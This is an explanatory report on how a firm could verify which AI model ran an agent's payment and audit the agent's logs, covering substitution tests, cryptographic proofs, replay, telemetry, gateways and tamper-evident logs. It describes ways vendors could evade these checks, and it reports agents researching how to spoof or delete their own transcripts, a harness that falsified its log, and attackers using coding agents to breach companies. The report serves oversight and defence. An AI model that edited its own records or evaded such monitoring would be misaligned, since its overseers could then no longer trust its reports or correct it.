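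With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest services. Under the same conditions, two older tests caught none of the cases in which a substitute model gave 10% of the answers. The table shows how often *API-TAIL* caught these cases when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute for 10% of answers | Short answers, fixed settings | Ordinary requests |
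|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Sibling model, Qwen3.6-35B | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling, Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| A different family, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The 0% result shows that the average can be misleading. Even when a quarter of the ordinary requests went to that version of the previous release, the test detected it only 7% of the time. The test also needs careful calibration. The developer of the claimed model penalises repetition on its own service, and the test would have flagged that service if the legitimate configurations had not included such penalties.

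*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check closed models such as Claude and GPT-6. The test by Miao and colleagues needs only a trusted service that offers the same model. It repeatedly asks both services for simple choices, such as a letter, a number or a colour, and compares how often each option comes up, because these frequencies differ between models. In 240 pairings of 16 models, each with one model fully replacing another, the test detected most substitutions with five questions and 250 requests. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the models priced.

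A positive result does not prove that the model changed, though, because a hidden instruction, a search tool or a change in settings can also produce one. A vendor could also evade the test by recognising its questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

These tests suit a firm that buys a well-known model through a reseller, since it can use the model maker's own service as the reference. If the firm suspects the maker itself, it has no independent reference. It could instead save answers from the week it tested the agent, repeat the questions daily and look for the date the answers changed. At 4.8 cents a day, this would cost less than $18 a year. But at the 5% significance level Miao and colleagues use, daily tests would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if the service never changed, so the firm would need a stricter threshold.

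None of this identifies which model handled a particular past payment. Even if the firm proved that the vendor had diverted a random 10% of requests to another model in September, there would still be a 90% chance that the right model had read the tenth invoice.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof can cover that single request. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then supplies with each answer a proof that the committed model produced this output from this input. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such zero-knowledge proofs work for neural networks. A model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. The checker can verify a sum without repeating it by sending the prover a series of random challenges, each of which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about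 a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a prover that cheated would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer in one of them.

This method suits vendors who keep their models secret, and the user does not have to trust a chip maker. But producing the proof takes the vendor a lot of computation, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value and its arithmetic uses integers of up to about 256 bits, whereas AI chips are built for 8 or 16. Xia and colleagues collected these figures, which come from different machines and settings.

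| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 seconds |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 tokens in about 2.5 minutes | 0.30 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute | 0.70 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | 0.019 seconds |

In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues estimated that cryptographic proofs take between 100 and 10,000 times as long as the computation itself, and thought them practical only for small models. The zkLLM result falls within that range: the graphics processor in that test could probably process 2,048 tokens in under half a second without a proof, so the proof took roughly two thousand times as long. At that rate, a proof would take more than two hours if the firm's agent sent 20,000 tokens of instructions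 and invoices in one step, and today's leading models are probably far larger than the one tested.

Attestable's figure of 53 tokens a second would make the estimate out of date. It is close to the speed at which one H100 can generate text for a single user with a model of that size. But according to noze, the company had not said by 12 August 2026 which proof system it used, so outsiders could not check whether a dishonest vendor could forge a proof. That is a serious omission for a user who wants to stop relying on the vendor's word.

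Methods that need less computation than a full proof give less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that checks only selected paths through the network. The vendor's part of the second method takes milliseconds, but its proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof, and a single check could presumably miss a small deviation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) considers full proofs infeasible for large models and instead adds a few extra tokens to a computation that already hides the user's data.

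Even a perfect proof covers only the computation it describes. It would show that the committed model turned a certain text into a payment call to the account ending in 9038, but not that the harness had copied the invoice into that text correctly or that the commitment belonged to the model named on the firm's bill.

### Running the agent again

Giving the agent the same ten invoices again may not reproduce its mistake. The random choice of tokens is one reason, and switching it off does not fully solve the problem. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several online services and to their own copies of the same two models, with each model set to pick the most probable token every time. The outputs never matched exactly. Graphics processors can add up the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences occasionally change which token is most probable, after which the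 two texts diverge.

The world outside the model changes too. The vendor may have retired the model, the supplier may have updated its website, and the email with the new bank details may be gone. An agent that reads today's version of a page is doing a different task. A rerun could also send another 4,200 euros, so the investigator has to replace the live tools with their saved results. A useful replay needs:

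- the exact text the model received at each step, including the system prompt and tool definitions
- the model's version, and continued access to it
- the settings that control randomness, with the random seed if there was one
- every tool result as it arrived, including web pages and files
- the version and configuration of the harness

With these, an investigator can rerun the step that went wrong many times. If the model returns the account ending in 4471 in all 300 runs, its true error rate on this input is probably below 1%, which makes the logged 9038 look suspicious. But a model that misreads the number once in a thousand runs would still get all 300 right about three times in four. The firm is examining this payment because it went wrong, so a rare misreading could still explain the log.

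Feeding the logged reply back to the model and reading off the probability of each token can be more informative. If the model gives the digits 9038 a one-in-a-billion chance, it is hard to believe that the model simply misread the number, provided the saved input and settings are right. A user can run this test alone if the model's weights are public. With a closed model, the vendor has to run it, and the user must trust the vendor to load the same model as before.

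For public models, several companies could run the same request and compare results. Xia and colleagues note that this check needs only one of the companies to be honest, once engineers have removed the differences between machines.

### Which changes would come to light?

| What the vendor changes | Hardware attestation | Statistical tests | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses another model for every request | Revealed if the measurement covers the weights | Usually revealed, given a trusted reference | Revealed |
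| Uses another model for one request in ten | Revealed if the measurement covers the weights | Sometimes revealed, but not for which requests | Revealed for each request with a proof |
| Uses a compressed copy of the model | Revealed if the measurement covers the weights | Often missed | Revealed |
| Adds a line to the instructions | Revealed if the measurement covers the instructions | May raise an alarm without showing the cause | Revealed if the user knows what the full input should be |
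| Alters the model's output | Revealed if the altering software is in the enclave | Missed if rare | Revealed |
| Gives the model a false tool result | Revealed if the harness is in the enclave | Missed | Missed |

The added instruction is the easiest of these to overlook. A vendor could load a system prompt after startup, like any other data. An enclave that measured only the program would have produced the same attestation before and after somebody changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. To fix this, the vendor would have to include a hash of the prompt in the measured settings, as Tinfoil does with the weights, and let the firm or an auditor read the prompt itself.

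## What does a user gain by keeping the log or running the agent?

Attestation and statistical tests let a user check software that the vendor still runs. A user can also take over part of the work. The small firm could have the vendor's software send its events to the firm's own server (telemetry export). It could route the agent's tool calls through a gateway, a relay program that the firm controls. It could run the agent software on an office computer and rent only the model, or run both the agent software and an open-weight model on its own machines.

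| Arrangement | What the firm sees directly | What it still takes from the vendor | Cost | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry export | What arrived, and when | The truth of every event | A server and storage | Setting up a log collector and device policies |
| Gateway for tool calls | Each call and reply that passes through | Model input and output; calls that bypass the gateway | A server that has to stay online | Managing credentials and access rules |
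| Local agent, hosted model | Files, commands and requests to the model | Which model ran, and how it produced the reply | A computer and the model fees | Isolating the agent, making backups |
| Local agent, open-weight model | The whole run, including the model | Nothing about the run | Graphics processors and someone to look after them | Running and updating a model server |

### Exporting the vendor's telemetry

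OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending a program's events to a server the customer chooses, called the collector. Anthropic supports it in Cowork and Claude Code, but sends nothing to the customer until an administrator sets a destination.

Suppose a Cowork session on the bookkeeper's computer paid the ten invoices. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes events that record each tool call, its duration, whether it succeeded and whether a person approved it. By default, the events leave out the tool's inputs, so the firm would see that a tool ran at 10:14 but not the account number. To get the number, the firm would have had to turn on content capture beforehand, through a policy that Anthropic expects administrators to install on each device. The policy doesn't apply to sessions that start on the web or a phone, or to scheduled tasks in the cloud,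 so the firm's collector would not have received the account number if the payment run had been scheduled there.

Claude Code has similar options. With tool details switched on, it truncates any input longer than 512 characters, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, which leaves room for an account number but not for a long email with new bank details. An employee can turn the export off unless administrators lock the settings. A settings file in the repository that Claude Code is working on can sometimes turn it off too.

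Anthropic says Cowork's telemetry "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes", but calls the events from Claude Code "the audit data source for Claude Code activity". Whether the firm could answer its question from either stream depends mostly on whether somebody had set that stream to include content, not on these descriptions. For Cowork customers on the Team plan, which includes telemetry but no central transcripts, the telemetry may still be the best central record available.

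Once an exported event reaches the firm's collector, Anthropic cannot edit that copy, and the firm decides how long to keep it. If Anthropic's transcript on day 90 showed a payment to the account ending in 4471 and the firm's copy showed 9038, the firm would see the conflict and could ask why.

But Anthropic's software still writes both records. Events from a local Cowork session come from the user's device, and those from a cloud session come from Anthropic's servers. A faulty harness could send the firm the same false entry it wrote in the vendor's log, and the two copies would match. Claude Code numbers its events, so a missing number may reveal an event lost in transit, but not one the software never produced.

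### Who can decrypt the vendor's copy?

Some business customers can have Anthropic encrypt stored data with a key they control. The customer creates the key in a key-management service at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, the company uses it to encrypt "certain data at rest", which includes stored chats, projects and files.

The vendor can still read the data while the service is running, because it has to decrypt a conversation to continue it. OpenAI lets customers add their own restrictions to the key, as long as OpenAI can still use it to encrypt and decrypt. A vendor with both permissions could also decrypt a log entry, change it and encrypt the new version. The key protects the record against someone who steals the stored files without access to the key, but it doesn't show whether anyone has altered the record.

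The firm does get one small independent record. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the cloud provider's audit log shows every operation Anthropic performs with the key. The firm might ask Anthropic about unusual activity, such as a burst of decryption at 3 a.m. But the entries may not show which conversation anyone opened, because such systems commonly use one master key to unlock many others.

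Revoking the key cuts off the vendor, but it can also destroy the evidence. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* warns that after a permanent revocation "the data is irretrievable by design", and that attaching a new key does not restore it. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK* warns that Anthropic cannot recover data encrypted with a deleted or disabled key. A firm that distrusted its vendor and deleted the key would lose the session log unless it had already exported a copy. If the firm already expected a lawsuit, the court might treat the deletion as destruction of evidence.

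A firm that uses a customer-managed key also has to fetch its audit events through the Compliance API, because Anthropic disables the "Export logs" button for Enterprise organisations that use one.

### Putting a gateway in front of the bank

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. A gateway sits between the agent and those tools. For the firm's payments, it could work like this:

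1. The agent sends its payment call to the gateway, which has the bank credential. The agent and its vendor do not.
2. The gateway records the account, amount and time.
3. It compares the account with the firm's list of suppliers, and asks the bookkeeper about any mismatch.
4. It adds the credential, forwards the call to the bank and records the reply.

The firm then has its own record of every payment made with that credential, whatever the vendor's log contains. An intruder in the vendor's vault would find no bank credential to steal. The supplier check might also have stopped the transfer of 4,200 euros, which a log cannot do.

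The gateway's record doesn't show why the agent requested the payment. If the request already contains 9038 when it reaches the gateway, the model may have misread the invoice or the harness may have changed the number, and the firm needs the vendor's record to tell which happened. The gateway also records only the traffic that passes through it. In Cowork, for example, the tool that fetches web pages runs on Anthropic's servers, so a gateway for the firm's payment tools would miss a page with a planted instruction. An agent with a browser might also bypass the gateway by paying through the bank's website, if the bookkeeper had left the browser logged in.

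A gateway is useful because the firm, or at least somebody other than the agent's vendor, writes the record. *Claude Cowork audit logging gap*, by MintMCP, which sells gateways, recommends them for a different reason, that Cowork activity is missing from Anthropic's audit systems. That argument is out of date now that the Compliance API includes Cowork transcripts. If the firm rents a hosted gateway instead of running its own, it has to trust the gateway company, which would then hold both the payment log and the bank credential.

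### Running the agent on an office computer

Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. By default, it saves a transcript of every session. *Lab Notes* (2026), a guide for forensic investigators, lists what each record contains, including the time, the tool, the exact command, its full output and the folder where it ran.

Long tasks can spread this material over many files. Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) introduces an early tool that combines these files into a history the user can browse, including the work of any child agents. The tool also works on sessions recorded before the user installed it. Replaying a session steps through the saved record without running the model again or sending another payment.

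The firm can also have Claude Code save each complete request to the model. These files contain the system prompt, the conversation so far and the tool results in full, though Anthropic removes the model's reasoning. If the firm had used this setting, it could look up the exact text that Claude Code sent just before the tenth payment and see whether the file conversion had garbled the account number.

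Anthropic's software also writes these files, but the firm can check them on its own machine. The operating system can log which programs ran, and a separate proxy can record the traffic to the model. Dai and colleagues used such records to expose a harness that falsified its log. For local Cowork sessions, Anthropic lets administrators run their own security sensor inside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The feature is in beta on Mac and Windows and does not work for cloud sessions.

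The user still can't see what happens after a request reaches Anthropic. Running an agent locally also has its own risks, since a hijacked agent on the bookkeeper's computer may be able to open anything the bookkeeper can.

Local files may also disappear sooner than the firm expects. Claude Code deletes transcripts older than 30 days unless someone changes the setting. A firm that kept the default could find on day 90 that the evidence had already been deleted from its own computer.

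### The Right to History

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people should have a complete, verifiable record of everything agents do on their own hardware. Zhang's software, PunkGo, puts a small trusted program called a kernel between the agents and the log. The agent cannot write to the log itself. It submits an action to the kernel, which handles it roughly as follows:

1. It checks that the agent has permission for this type of action on this target.
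2. It calculates what the action costs and reserves that amount from the agent's budget.
3. It checks the format of the submission.
4. It charges the budget and adds an entry to a log protected by a Merkle tree.
5. It returns a receipt with the entry's number and hash.

The budget stops a faulty agent from flooding the log. In one test, Zhang gave an agent a budget of 100 units and deducted 15 for each change. The kernel accepted six changes and rejected the seventh.

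The user can require approval for certain actions, such as payments. The kernel then logs each request and waits for a person to decide. If the person refuses, the agent still loses 20% of the reserved amount, which discourages repeated requests.

Only these held requests are sure to enter the log before a decision to go ahead. For an ordinary command, the agent acts first and reports afterwards. Its report must include the command's exit code, which exists only once the command has finished. The kernel checks the report's format but not whether it is true.

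Holding a request does not stop the agent from acting, because the kernel runs nothing itself. An agent that had the bank password could pay before asking for approval, or never report the payment. The firm could prevent this by combining PunkGo with a gateway that holds the password and pays only after the kernel has logged an approval.

Zhang's proof that the log is complete therefore covers only actions that the agent submits, has permission for and has the resources for. PunkGo leaves refused attempts out of the log by design. The firm would lose important evidence as a result, since a failed attempt to pay a stranger could be the first sign of a planted instruction.

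Zhang measured the kernel on a Windows desktop with a 20-core Intel processor:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to record an action | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, depending on its type |
| Actions recorded per second | About 390 to 450 |
| Size of the proof for one entry among 10,000 | 448 bytes |
| Time to produce that proof | About 19 milliseconds |

This is easily fast enough for one person's agent, which Zhang expects to take between a few hundred and a few thousand actions a day. The bigger problem is that each new entry takes longer to add as the log grows, and a test with 100,000 entries proved impractical. At 1,000 actions a day, a log would reach that size in 100 days. Zhang attributes the slowdown to the way the software loads old hashes and expects a better method to fix it.

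PunkGo's design assumes that the kernel's code is correct, that the hardware works and that nobody with full administrator access interferes. In another test, Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, and the entry no longer matched the original root. But an administrator could stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the whole tree. PunkGo therefore protects a user from an agent, but it does not protect an outsider, such as the firm's vendor or a court, from the user.

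### Running the model too

If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can save the exact input, the output, the full reasoning text and the settings that control randomness. It can also keep the model's weights. A hosted vendor may have retired its model by day 90, but the firm could still load its saved weights and test how likely the model was to produce the logged reply.

The firm would also avoid refusals like those Hugging Face got when it asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse its attack logs, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts.

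The main objection is that the strongest models are closed, so a firm that runs its own agent may get a better record but a less accurate agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed model misreads one invoice in 5,000 and an open one misreads one in 500. A firm that pays ten invoices a month would expect one mistake about every 42 years with the closed model and about every four years with the open one. Losing 4,200 euros every four years might cost more than the better log is worth. For a firm with millions of euros at stake, or data that must not leave the building, running its own agent could easily be worth the extra mistakes.

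The equipment is also expensive. A model with 140 gigabytes of weights does not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard NVIDIA H100, so the firm would need at least two of these processors, plus someone to maintain them. It could rent the processors from a cloud company, but that company would then control the machines.

When a firm hosts the agent itself, the harness still controls what goes into the log. A bug in free software on the firm's server can drop an entry, as a bug in a vendor's software can, and the firm would have no vendor to ask for a second copy.

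### What if the user forges the log?

A firm that keeps its own log can rewrite it. Suppose the firm sues the start-up that supplied its payment software, and produces a log showing that the bookkeeper approved the account ending in 4471. The start-up could reply that the screen showed an account ending in 9038 and that the firm edited the entry after losing the money. A hash chain would not disprove this, because the firm could have recomputed the hashes after editing the entry.

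The firm can answer most of the objection by sending the log's root to an outside party at 18:00 every day. If the bookkeeper approved the payment at 10:14, the firm had less than eight hours to change the entry without leaving a mismatch, and it probably didn't know then that anything was wrong.

The start-up would be a good recipient, since it is the party most likely to dispute the log. It could send the firm its own roots in return, so that neither side could rewrite its history unnoticed. A dishonest firm might still prepare two logs, send each log's root to a different outsider, and choose between them later. Naming one recipient in the contract would prevent this. PunkGo already exports signed roots in a standard format, but Zhang leaves sending and comparing them to future work.

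The firm cannot recover a lost log from its root. If the bookkeeper's laptop breaks and there is no backup, the outsider still holds the hash, but the firm has no log to check against it. The firm therefore needs a second copy of the log as well as an outside copy of the root.

The agent may alter the log too, because a program usually has the same access to files as the person who started it. In one incident, agents researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts", according to METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026). A firm can reduce this risk by running the log under a separate account, or by sending each entry immediately to a computer that the agent cannot change. Telemetry export helps even a firm that trusts its vendor, because the collector's copy survives if the agent edits the transcript on the laptop.

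### How much does a local log give away?

In June 2026, security researchers at OpenAnalysis (OALABS) showed how much local logs can reveal. An attacker had taken over someone else's server and used it to run Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent. The server's owner downloaded the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the folder contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, with the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and the few occasions when safeguards had blocked a request. The folder held so much material that OALABS had Claude write a program to sort it.

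The sessions and other files in the folder documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. The sessions also revealed details about the attacker. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker had asked Claude to help edit a CV containing a full name, location and education history, and had confirmed a home internet address in another session. The logs did not show whether the attacker had made money from the stolen data.

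The record also included the sessions of a bystander, a software developer whose server was compromised on 2 February. The attacker copied Claude Code from the developer instead of installing it, and two weeks after the compromise copied the whole server, including months of the developer's sessions about website design and other harmless projects. OALABS separated the two users by putting the sessions in chronological order. An investigator who checked only whose installation it was might have suspected the developer of the attacks.

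The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. A similar find today might contain less of the models' reasoning, because Anthropic's recent models return an empty reasoning field by default. It would still contain the prompts, commands and results.

Logs like these are easy to obtain. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a large collection of prompt logs that malicious users left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Ordinary users leave the same files. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) warns that the agent's folders may also contain access tokens and keys to cloud accounts. A thief who copies those folders could therefore read the firm's past sessions and start new ones in its name. The firm can limit the damage by keeping its archived logs on a different machine from the credentials.

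Opponents in a lawsuit can also demand a local log from the firm. The US email privacy law may stop a vendor from giving a conversation to a civil litigant, but it doesn't protect the copy on the firm's disk. If the unpaid supplier sued, its lawyers could ask for the transcript of the payment and whatever the bookkeeper had typed about the supplier. The firm would at least know about the demand and could object, whereas a secrecy order might stop a vendor from telling the firm about a warrant.

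Moving the log to the office does not necessarily remove it from the vendor's servers. If the firm uses a hosted model, every prompt still goes there, and the vendor may keep it for 30 days or longer. Once the firm expects a lawsuit, it also has to preserve its own copy, which means switching off Claude Code's automatic deletion before the transcript of the tenth payment is 30 days old.
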